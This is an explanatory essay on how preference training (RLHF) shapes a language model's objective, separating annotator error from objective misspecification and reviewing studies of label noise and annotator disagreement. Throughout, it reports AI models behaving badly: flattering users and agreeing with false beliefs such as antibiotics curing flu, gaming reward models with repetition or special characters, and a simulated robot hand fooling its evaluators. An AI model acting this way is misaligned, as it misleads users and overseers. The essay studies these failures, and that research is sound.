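# Separating annotator error from objective misspecification in preference-trained models

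## How does a preference-trained model acquire its objective?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of documents, most of them from the web, and at that stage it can only continue the text it receives. Given the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006, it may finish the sentence and then continue with unrelated dates and scraps of web pages. Developers then train it further to turn it into an assistant. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous through ChatGPT in late 2022. In RLHF, a person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers use many such choices to adjust the model until it tends to produce the sort of response that people picked.

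Developers use preference training because they have no formula for a good answer. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Assistants are now also trained in other ways, such as on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and AI models supply some of the comparisons that people once made. But according to Lambert, the leading companies still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

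A drawback of preference training is that nobody states the model's objective in full. The model learns it indirectly from a long series of choices, and models trained this way have acquired habits that no developer asked for, such as padding their answers, flattering users and stating falsehoods confidently.

The running example of such a habit is what researchers call sycophancy, where an assistant agrees with a user who is wrong. It drew wide attention after an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Suppose a user believes that antibiotics cure the flu and asks an assistant how many days a course takes to work. Antibiotics act on bacteria, and a virus causes flu. A sycophantic assistant names a number of days and wishes the user a quick recovery, when it could have politely explained that antibiotics will not help. The assistant's developers presumably wanted the correcting answer. How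 they could have ended up with the other one depends on the steps between deciding what they wanted and finishing the model.

### From a wish to a pile of labels

Developers start from an intended objective, which is what they want the model to do, including everything they failed to write down. They use it to derive a criterion, the standard they ask annotators to apply. An annotator here is anyone who compares responses for training, whether a paid worker, an expert or an ordinary user.

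In commercial data collection, the criterion is a long document. Lambert describes the buyer and vendor agreeing on detailed instructions, including priorities and corner cases, before any data arrives. But when a chat product asks a user which of two answers they prefer, the user's only instructions are the wording of the question and the layout of the screen.

A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt an annotator judged better, but not why. Some interfaces offer an eight-step scale from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), gives an example about emailing a professor about a late assignment. The preferred response recommends a polite explanation and supplies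 a draft. The rejected one recommends just saying you were busy, because professors have to deal with it. The tutorial describes the preferred response as reflecting politeness and professionalism. That is surely right, but the response is also several times longer and contains a template, and the label alone does not show which of these differences led the annotator to prefer it.

### From labels to scores

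Annotators can judge only a limited number of pairs, while training needs a verdict on any response the model might produce. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a second model that gives each response a score. It is usually a language model with a small added component that outputs a single number. The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

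Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores one point higher, the probability that an annotator prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a gap of two points gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, and a single score can't be interpreted on its own.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the formula assigns high probability to the choices annotators made. For each pair, training computes a penalty, −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and changes the model to reduce it. Suppose the agreeing answer about antibiotics currently scores one point higher than the other answer. A label in its favor gives a penalty of 0.31 and widens the gap slightly, while a label against it gives a penalty of 1.31 and narrows the gap by almost three times as much.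 If 73% of annotators choose the agreeing answer, these changes balance at a gap of one point, and the fit settles there.

Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula from what economists call a random utility model, in which a person perceives each response's true score plus some random noise and picks whichever total is higher. If the noise follows a standard Gumbel distribution, Bradley-Terry follows exactly. The formula therefore accounts for annotators who waver or slip at random around one shared scale of quality, but it has no separate term for anything else that affects their choices. The fitted gap is one point whether the 73% misread the instructions, believed in antibiotics themselves, or exactly followed an instruction to favor friendliness.

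### From scores to behavior

In the last stage, the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert reports that, if this process is left unchecked, models can increase their reward by repeating text, switching languages or filling their answers with special characters.

The usual restraint is a KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL for short, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In this setting it is the average, over responses the new model produces, of the logarithm of the new model's probability for the response divided by the starting model's. Training then maximizes

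average score − (1/β) × KL(new model, starting model)

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this notation, in which β is optimization pressure, or how hard training pushes the model toward high scores. A larger β penalizes drift from the starting model less. The exact solution is a model that gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(β × score).

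Suppose the starting model gives the agreeing answer 20% of the time and the correcting answer 80%, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher. After training, the model gives the agreeing answer 40% of the time at β = 1 and 83% at β = 3. If the reward model had favored the correction by one point instead, training at β = 3 would have cut agreement to about 1%.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training the language model. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N candidate answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. N controls how strongly the reward model affects the output, as β does in training. If each candidate has a one-in-five chance of agreeing with the user, and every agreeing candidate outscores every correcting one, the user gets an agreeing answer 59% of the time with four candidates and 97% with sixteen.

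Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on labeled pairs, without a separate reward model. It inverts the exact solution above, so that a response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the starting model. Training on the Bradley-Terry penalty with these scores raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

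### Four places where the objective can change

Developers turn their intention into a criterion, annotators apply the criterion to label responses, the labels are used to train a reward model, and the reward model is used to train the final model. The objective can change at each step.

Earlier surveys drew similar distinctions, mostly between the components of the training process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that separating reward learning from the training of the policy, the model that writes the answers, lets researchers evaluate the reward model in isolation. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) calls the gaps between reward-model training, policy training and evaluation "objective mismatch". The best-known scheme, in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human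 Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), sorts failures into those of the human feedback, the reward model and the policy. It mentions the choice of annotator instructions only briefly, as a "second layer of arbitrary choice" within the feedback category, alongside tired, biased and careless annotators. But writing a standard and applying it are different jobs, usually done by different people, and separating them gives four handovers instead of three stages.

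The characteristic failure between intention and criterion is objective misspecification, in which the criterion omits or distorts part of what the developers want. Suppose the instructions ask for the response that a user would find most helpful and pleasant, and never mention facts. An annotator who picks the answer about antibiotics that agrees with the user has labeled correctly by that criterion, but training on such labels still teaches the assistant to agree. Lambert suspects that much sycophancy arises this way. He thinks it reflects human tendencies that often lie outside the labeling criteria anyone would think to give annotators.

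Even if the instructions put accuracy first, annotator error can produce the same labels. An annotator error is a label that the criterion would not support if someone applied it with enough time and information. Shapira and colleagues suggest two causes. An annotator may know that the user is wrong and still prefer the answer that feels kinder or saves the user's face, or the annotator may share the user's misconception. They conjecture that the second cause matters most when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, but they have not tested this.

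Honest disagreement enters at the same point. Two annotators may agree about the medicine but differ over how blunt a correction should be, without either being mistaken. Lambert also lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values. If they follow their own values, they are not applying the written criterion, and the first two handovers are harder to separate in practice than in theory.

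A model can also become sycophantic when the instructions are good and every label is correct. Suppose annotators always prefer the response that corrects a mistaken user, but users in the data are rarely mistaken. In most pairs, the better response then also agrees with the user, so a reward model can fit nearly all the labels by rewarding agreement itself. This is a learning error, because the reward model departs from what the correct labels were meant to teach. It can happen because the data has too few pairs in which the accurate response disagrees with the user.

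Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that scores drift from human judgment at this step. They rewrote responses to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness, one feature at a time. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority verdict with the scores of four reward models. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between the feature and preference was −0.12 for humans and +0.36 for a reward model.

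Part of the gap may come from a difference between two groups of judges, because the people who judged the rewritten pairs did not provide the reward models' training labels. In the running example of sycophancy, the reward models favored the sycophantic version about as often as people did overall, but they disagreed with the human majority on a substantial share of individual pairs. General-purpose language models acting as judges preferred the sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

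Optimizing against a reward model magnifies any bias already in its scores. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in how often a model agrees with false claims depends on whether agreeing responses are over-represented among the high-scoring ones. To measure this bias in public reward models, they added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and generated 64 responses to each question that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

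That establishes a good deal about the last step but very little about the earlier ones. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy looks like a feature of human preferences rather than a failure of reward modeling. But their proofs assume a reward model fitted to unlimited data, which largely rules out learning error, and in their experiments they measured scores without examining the labels behind them. They treat a reward that favors bad answers as a faulty specification when a program checks the answers, as with software tests, but they interpret a systematic tilt as a statistical trace of the feedback when people supply the labels. Even if that interpretation is right, the trace does not show whether the annotators followed their instructions. And when a reward model is fitted to limited data, the fitting could also have produced a one-point lead for the wrong answer about antibiotics.

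## What separates a labeling mistake from an incomplete objective?

Preference training involves at least two standards for judging a label: the criterion that annotators receive and the objective that developers intend. A label can be right by one and wrong by the other.

When OpenAI developed InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it told the annotators who labeled the training data to rank helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). For the final evaluation, it told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. If one answer was more helpful and the other more truthful, an annotator who chose the helpful one would have labeled correctly during training but, in most cases, incorrectly during the evaluation.

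Annotator error occurs when a label doesn't match the criterion annotators were given, while objective misspecification occurs when that criterion doesn't match what the developers intended. A label can be affected by either problem, both or neither, and when both occur they can cancel out. For example, if the instructions ask for the more pleasant answer about antibiotics and an annotator accidentally clicks on the one that corrects a misconception, the label violates the instructions but serves the developers' real aim.

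An annotator error is random if it is unrelated to the features of the responses, as when a finger slips. If each of eleven annotators independently errs one time in five, their majority is wrong about 1% of the time. A systematic error biases choices in the same direction whenever a particular feature is present. If 60% of annotators believe that antibiotics cure the flu and choose accordingly, a majority of eleven favors the wrong answer about 75% of the time, and adding annotators makes that more likely.

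A learning error arises later, in the reward model. InstructGPT's developers suspected a problem of this kind. When they asked the model why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave theories about how a sock helps the brain leave its meditative state. The developers thought the training data contained too few questions with false premises for the model to learn to challenge such premises.

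When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The developers suspected that this habit of hedging came partly from their own instructions, which told annotators to reward epistemic humility, or openness about the limits of one's knowledge. That would make it objective misspecification, unless the instructions asked for humility only where there was real doubt. In that case, annotators who rewarded it in answers about pumpkins were mistaken.

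Honest disagreement is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whose judgment is final. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time for. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide the matter themselves, as a representative sample of the public.

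Suppose two annotators disagree about how bluntly to correct the user who believes in antibiotics. If their job is to extend the developers' judgment, and the developers have a view, at least one annotator is mistaken. If they are supplying evidence about public taste, their disagreement is part of what the developers want to measure. If they have the authority to decide, no outside answer can make them wrong, although Coyne adds that they must still interpret a word like "harmful" reasonably.

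OpenAI's team said it was aligning InstructGPT to its researchers' preferences. In work from the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. An unusual reading of "helpful" could therefore count as an error at OpenAI but not at Anthropic.

### Five labels to sort

The clearest example of annotator error is a programmer who prefers a piece of code because they missed the bug in it. If the instructions call for working code, the programmer would have chosen differently with enough time and knowledge.

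Competent people make this kind of mistake. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to hide bugs in code written by ChatGPT and had contractors from the same pool review it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example, but they caught substantially fewer of the bugs than AI critics did. The researchers blamed mainly short reviews, then gaps in the reviewers' knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs. The reviewers wrote critiques rather than comparing two answers, but they came from the pool that labeled ChatGPT's training data.

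A reviewer who occasionally skims a line makes random errors, but one who doesn't know a particular software library will miss the same kind of bug every time, and their labels will favor code that merely looks right.

The definition is harder to apply when nobody could have had "enough time and information". Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of toward the object, because the annotators couldn't tell the difference. If they were supposed to judge whether the hand was grasping the object, their labels were errors, but no amount of care would have prevented them.

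Suppose an annotator checks both answers about antibiotics, knows which one is false, and picks it because the instructions call for warmth and never mention accuracy. This is objective misspecification, and more careful annotators would only follow the flawed instructions more closely. The case is less clear if annotators are told to pick the more "helpful" answer, since most people would take that to include accuracy. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes each preference label as an act of interpretation, in which the annotator decides what broad and sometimes conflicting principles require in a particular case.

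*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) defines more exactly when written principles settle a case. If every principle favors the same response, choosing the other is irrational by those principles. If principles conflict, or none favors either response, the annotator has to use discretion. In the antibiotics pair, neither choice is an annotator error if the developers' instructions call for both warmth and accuracy without ranking them.

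Closing such a gap takes detailed instructions. Those for InstructGPT's final evaluation rank truthfulness above helpfulness for most tasks, with an exception if one answer is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical advice. They still end by telling annotators to use their best judgment.

A user who truthfully reports liking a flattering answer has labeled correctly if the screen asked only which answer they liked. Casper and colleagues point out that reward models learn from human approval rather than human benefit, so developers who wanted benefit asked the wrong question. But suppose the answer flatters the user by agreeing that antibiotics work on the flu, and the user likes it only because they believe it. They would prefer a correction if they knew the truth. The definition of annotator error assumes the annotator has enough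 information, so this label is arguably an error. A user who would enjoy the flattery even after learning the truth has made no mistake, although both users give the same label.

People also value some things as a means to something else. A student may value praise because it usually keeps them working. If the student says they like praise, they are labeling honestly. If the learned reward then treats praise as the goal, it is unclear whether the question or the learning method is at fault. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in a simple constructed example, a reward learned from human judgments can produce severely misaligned behavior if the learner confuses means with ends even slightly.

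If the instructions don't specify length, two annotators who prefer different lengths disagree honestly. InstructGPT's evaluators had instructions to favor answers that were not "overly long or rambling". Preferring an obviously rambling answer is therefore an error, but the instructions don't settle whether two paragraphs are better than four. If the developers wanted short answers but forgot to say so, the disagreement is still honest, and the criterion is also incomplete.

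Labels from annotators who have no opinion but choose anyway are the hardest to classify. If the instructions favor one response and the annotator didn't check which, the label is an annotator error. The error is random if they choose by chance and systematic if they always pick the longer answer. But if the responses are equally good by the criterion, neither choice violates it, and the label still records a preference that nobody has. InstructGPT's interface encouraged ties for outputs of similar quality, but an interface that forces a choice between two responses will keep producing such labels.

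### Was there a preference to record?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many annotation responses don't reflect genuine preferences. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found that the correlation was quite low on several issues. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types and illustrate them with cases in which one person rated the same exchange more than once on a 100-point scale.

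A non-attitude is a response from an annotator who has no preference but has to answer. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Such responses contain no information about values, and Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude them or give them less weight. A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. When a chatbot declined to take a side on whether Kanye West was a good role model, one annotator rated the reply 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it could seem either balanced or evasive. These responses contain a weak signal, and the remedy is to ask better questions and interpret the answers cautiously.

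A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the measuring process. For example, one annotator gave both 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the user's words, and the 47 suggests that they hadn't read it. Developers should address artifacts by repairing the task or screening the annotators. A genuine preference reflects the annotator's own values or tastes and usually stays the same when someone repeats or rewords the question. Developers can train on genuine preferences and, where annotators differ, use methods that represent more than one view.

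The types can be hard to tell apart. Non-attitudes and constructed preferences both produce unstable ratings, so the researchers separate them by judging whether the content could give anyone a reason for a preference. They also accept that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, which the Bradley-Terry formula would represent as a gap of 1.1 points. But the formula would give the same gap for an annotator with no preference who always clicked the first answer, if A came first 75% of the time. The distinction can affect results, since some majority verdicts about harm flipped when the researchers removed the least consistent annotators from one dataset.

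However, consistent judgments can still be wrong. A programmer who doesn't know a library will probably miss the same bug next month, and a user who believes in antibiotics will keep preferring answers that agree with that belief. Both errors could be mistaken for genuine preferences.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used a related method. Four annotators decided whether one statement follows from another and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations without knowing who had written them. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation. For example, one annotator had justified a label about Jesuits in Asia with a remark about a speaker who doesn't understand, then rejected that explanation on rereading it. The method catches slips like this without an answer key. Like the previous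 method, though, it can't catch a mistake that the annotator still believes.

### When "helpful" means two things

Another kind of measurement artifact can pass consistency checks. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Suppose a frightened user with the flu asks about antibiotics. One answer explains clearly why they won't work, and another offers comfort. An annotator who reads "helpful" as informative picks the first answer, and one who reads it as supportive picks the second. Each applies their reading correctly and would probably make the same choice a month later.

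Changing the question would reveal the flaw. Both annotators would presumably pick the explanation if asked which answer is more informative, and the other answer if asked which is more comforting. They disagree only about what the word on the screen means. Psychometricians call this a failure of measurement invariance, because one question measures different things in different people. If the annotators agreed on the meaning but still disagreed about whether a frightened person needs comfort more than facts, they would differ in values. Personalized models might make sense in that case, but they would be a poor remedy for an ambiguous word.

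Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) found in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that instructions can have a large effect on agreement. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups, which all labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.20 in the group that reported whether they personally felt a post was hateful, and 0.78 in the group that used detailed guidelines to judge whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition, and its kappa was 0.15.

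Detailed guidelines therefore produced much more agreement, though this doesn't show that they captured the right idea of hate speech. Coyne suspects that vague instructions partly explain the low agreement common in preference data. Annotators asked to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, their own views or their community's standards. If the developers intended one reading but didn't convey it, the criterion is misspecified, even though the annotators disagree honestly.

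### Judging an objective by its results

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) draw the distinction differently. They study rewards that a person writes directly for a robot or other agent, and call a reward misspecified when it fails to produce the outcomes the person expects.

In the formal version, each expectation limits how often the agent visits certain states. For example, "Never enter the unsafe room" sets the limit to zero. The person picks a reward that would satisfy every expectation if their beliefs about how the agent and its surroundings work were true. The reward is misspecified if, in the agent's actual surroundings, at least one policy that earns the maximum reward breaks an expectation.

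Suppose a supervisor has confused two switches, one that takes a robot to a safe state and one that takes it to an unsafe state. The supervisor chooses a reward that leads the robot to press the wrong switch. Any reward that worked would look wrong to the supervisor, so there is no single "true" reward to recover. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the agent instead ask which states it must reach or avoid. In simulated grid worlds of up to 144 squares, their algorithm averaged between one and about fourteen questions, depending on the task. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) extends the approach to subgoals that the user never stated.

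In preference training, the same failure can count as annotator error or as a misspecified objective, depending on the standard used. Suppose the instructions put accuracy first, and the developers believe that annotators will spot false medical claims. The annotators miss them, and the assistant learns to agree with users' false claims about antibiotics. Judged by the instructions, the annotators made errors. But the developers were also wrong about what annotators would do with those instructions, so the objective was badly specified by the standard of what the developers expected.

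This view has some merit. Developers choose the annotators, set the time limits and design the screen, so they bear some responsibility for errors they could have foreseen. They can also check outcomes without first writing down everything they want. But under this view, missed facts, missing instructions and a badly fitted reward model would all count as misspecification if they led to the same flattery, even though each needs a different repair. Mechergui and Sreedharan also set aside mistakes in writing down or communicating the reward, which are the nearest equivalent to a labeling mistake.

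Judging labels by the criterion annotators were given separates labeling mistakes from an incomplete objective, but only if the criterion is specific enough to misapply. If annotators are told only to pick the response they prefer, very few labels can count as errors, and most bad labels are evidence that the developers asked the wrong question.

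## How many preference labels are mistakes, and how many are honest disagreement?

The common estimate that 20 to 40% of preference labels are noisy comes mostly from measurements of how often two judges disagree. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) uses that range but defines a noisy label as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's verdict. Under that definition, up to 40% of labels would be annotator errors.

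Gao and colleagues list noise rates from earlier work, but only one entry, 19 to 37%, concerns human annotators, and the rest concern AI judges and reward models. The human figure comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), for which 58 people compared six chatbots' answers to 80 questions. When two people judged the same pair of answers and both picked a winner, they agreed 81% of the time. When ties counted as a third option, they agreed 63% of the time. The 19% and 37% are the corresponding disagreement rates. Nobody checked the labels against an answer key or a separate panel of experts. The 58 people were themselves meant to be the experts because most were graduate students, although Gao and colleagues describe them as crowd workers.

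The list also gives AI judges a noise rate of 15 to 34% on the same questions, which matches how often GPT-4 disagreed with those 58 people. The figures mean only that GPT-4 agreed with a typical person slightly more often than another person did, which can happen if a judge tends to side with the majority. Reading them as error rates would imply that GPT-4 was more accurate than the people it was measured against.

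Annotators' disagreement rate can differ from their error rate even when every question has one right answer. Two annotators who each independently mislabeled 10.6% of pairs would disagree on 19% of them. Two annotators with different tastes could also disagree on 19% of pairs without either making an error.

The MT-Bench researchers collected one piece of evidence about mistakes by showing people GPT-4's judgment when it differed from their own vote. People called the judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some of those willing to change had presumably noticed a mistake, but others may have deferred to a confident argument when the two answers were close in quality.

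Comparing annotators with outside experts comes closer to measuring error. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* that human annotators' scores were consistent with those of domain experts about 70% of the time, compared with about 64% for AI annotators. The remaining 30% is an error rate only if the experts used the same criterion as the annotators and that criterion gave one right answer in each case. Experts also disagree with one another, as the MT-Bench votes show.

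### Estimates without a second opinion

Other estimates come from software such as Cleanlab, which flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that Cleanlab flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, but 39% in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons, and 48% in SHP, which draws on Reddit users' votes.

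The form of the labels may explain part of the gap, since Anthropic's annotators are unlikely to have been ten times as careless as HelpSteer's. Pan and colleagues train models that take one response at a time as input. That suits HelpSteer, whose annotators scored each response separately. In HH-RLHF, a label records only that one response beat another, and a model given one response has no information about how bad the other was. A mediocre response that beat a terrible one may then look mislabeled.

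*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) also infers wrong labels from a model's scores. The researchers reversed the labels on the 20% of pairs with the weakest measured preference for the chosen response, and the resulting reward model did better on test data. They attributed the noise mainly to inconsistent annotation. But reversing a label can help whenever the original conflicts with the pattern in the other labels, whether the annotator was careless or had unusual tastes.

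The evidence in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) is more indirect. When researchers deliberately reversed some labels, reward models trained on HH-RLHF lost confidence faster than those trained on most of the other datasets. They suggest that HH-RLHF may have had more noise to begin with. But they also found that its paired responses are much more alike, and the difficulty of ranking similar responses could produce the same uncertainty.

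In robotics, researchers can check people's preferences between two attempts against a programmed reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels for a simulated hand handling a pen contradicted this reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another. The researchers call the labels exceptionally noisy, but coin flips would contradict the reward only about 50% of the time. If the excess isn't due to chance, people were judging by something other than the reward, perhaps how natural the movement looked. That could be a systematic annotator error, or the programmed reward may have left out something people care about.

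### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined annotator disagreements using the individual labels behind two datasets that had previously been public only in combined form. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and could report a significant preference, a slight preference or a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between the ratings as a preference.

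Annotators diverged on 39% of response pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. These figures weight each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between two strong, opposite preferences counts much more than one between a slight preference and a tie.

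The researchers drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they assigned the same causes.

| Possible cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
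| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output in a response | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because one pair can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator errors.

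The last row concerns errors in the responses, not errors by annotators. Annotators may miss an error in a response, or notice it and differ over how much it matters. In one HelpSteer2 example, the user asked about an algorithm for finding a generator of a mathematical group, and a response offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator who didn't notice the problem made a mistake if the criterion included correctness. An annotator who noticed it and still preferred the response for its clarity may not have made a mistake, depending on how the instructions ranked clarity and correctness.

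The other rows can also contain annotator errors. If someone had preferred a rambling answer against the instructions, the researchers would still have listed length as the cause. They also inferred the causes from the pairs, without asking the annotators. When two responses differ in length, length is a plausible reason for a disagreement even if one annotator clicked at random.

In MultiPref, annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs, and 14% of those pairs had a faulty response, which is roughly 5.5% of all pairs. In HelpSteer2, both rates were 24%, which gives about 5.8%. These figures are well below the 20 to 40% estimate, but they leave out every pair in which all the annotators missed the fault.

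These shares are imprecise. Even if they rest on 100 pairs from each dataset, sampling error alone means the true share could be from about 9 to 22% for MultiPref, where the estimate is 14%, and from about 17 to 33% for HelpSteer2, where it is 24%. The coders also disagreed about the full set of causes for each pair, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

### Annotators who disagree with themselves

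If a disagreement reflects settled tastes, each person should give roughly the same answer when asked again. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this with two datasets of 100-point ratings. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is. The researchers compared each person's ratings of similar items and called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

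In PluriHarms, 36% of 673 pairs of ratings were inconsistent. The rate for PRISM is less clear, because the main analysis gives 20% of 683 pairs but a robustness check with the same similarity threshold gives 55% of about 44,000 pairs.

In 44 cases in the PRISM data, someone gave clearly different ratings to exactly the same exchange. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In PluriHarms, they compared ratings of prompts that made the same request in different words, and 17% differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls at 100, then rated a reworded version at 0.

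They report, as their main result, that removing the less consistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves the average rating by about 13 points. The shift in the average should be smaller, because 13 points is the difference between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

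The flipped verdicts come from simulated panels of five annotators. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of the annotators reached a different verdict from whole-group panels on 17 prompts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% appears to add the two counts. Removing only the less consistent annotators would flip about 11% of verdicts.

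It is also unclear whether this filter removes mistakes. It measures inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. It doesn't use repeated questions. By this measure, a person who gives every self-harm prompt a 90 looks more consistent than one who rates a request for help differently from a request for methods, even though the second person may have read more carefully.

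The more consistent annotators also tended to rate prompts as more harmful, so removing the less consistent ones makes the verdicts stricter. The researchers had no outside standard to show that stricter verdicts are more accurate, and they leave open whether filtering annotators this way would improve a reward model.

Even a well-designed repeat test misses an error when the annotator misreads the question the same way both times. Suppose a rating is the sum of three parts: the score the annotator would give if they understood the question as intended, a shift caused by misreading it, and a random slip. The repeat test subtracts one rating from the other. The first two parts don't change, so they cancel out and the test detects only the slips.

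A developer who gave more weight to consistent annotators would also give more weight to anyone who misreads a word such as "helpful" the same way every time. To find such misreadings, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about what they think the criteria mean, or testing statistically whether an item works differently for different groups.

### The same responses, judged in two ways

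How developers ask the question also affects which annotators disagree, and about which responses. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) took 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data and had 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, judge them in two formats. In one, annotators rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, picked the better one or neither, and said how much better it was. The same two annotators judged each pair in both formats, at different times and in a different order.

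Annotators agreed about as much on the ratings (weighted kappa of 0.48) as on the comparisons (0.43), but they tended to disagree on different items in the two formats. How much they disagreed about an item in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with how much they disagreed about it in the other. The lists of the most disputed items in each format had an overlap of 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical.

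Individual annotators were not very consistent across formats either. The preference implied by a person's ratings matched their direct choice 60% of the time. Two different people agreed 59% of the time in the direct comparison. Many of the mismatches involved a tie in one format and a preference in the other. Outright reversals were less common, at about 12% for the same person across formats and 19% between two people in the direct comparison.

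If stable differences in taste caused most of the large disagreements, the same two people should have disagreed about the same items both times. Differences in strictness explain part of the mismatch, because a strict rater and a lenient one can disagree about every score and still prefer the same response. But people often failed to reproduce their own preferences, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues may attribute too much disagreement to stable individual tastes.

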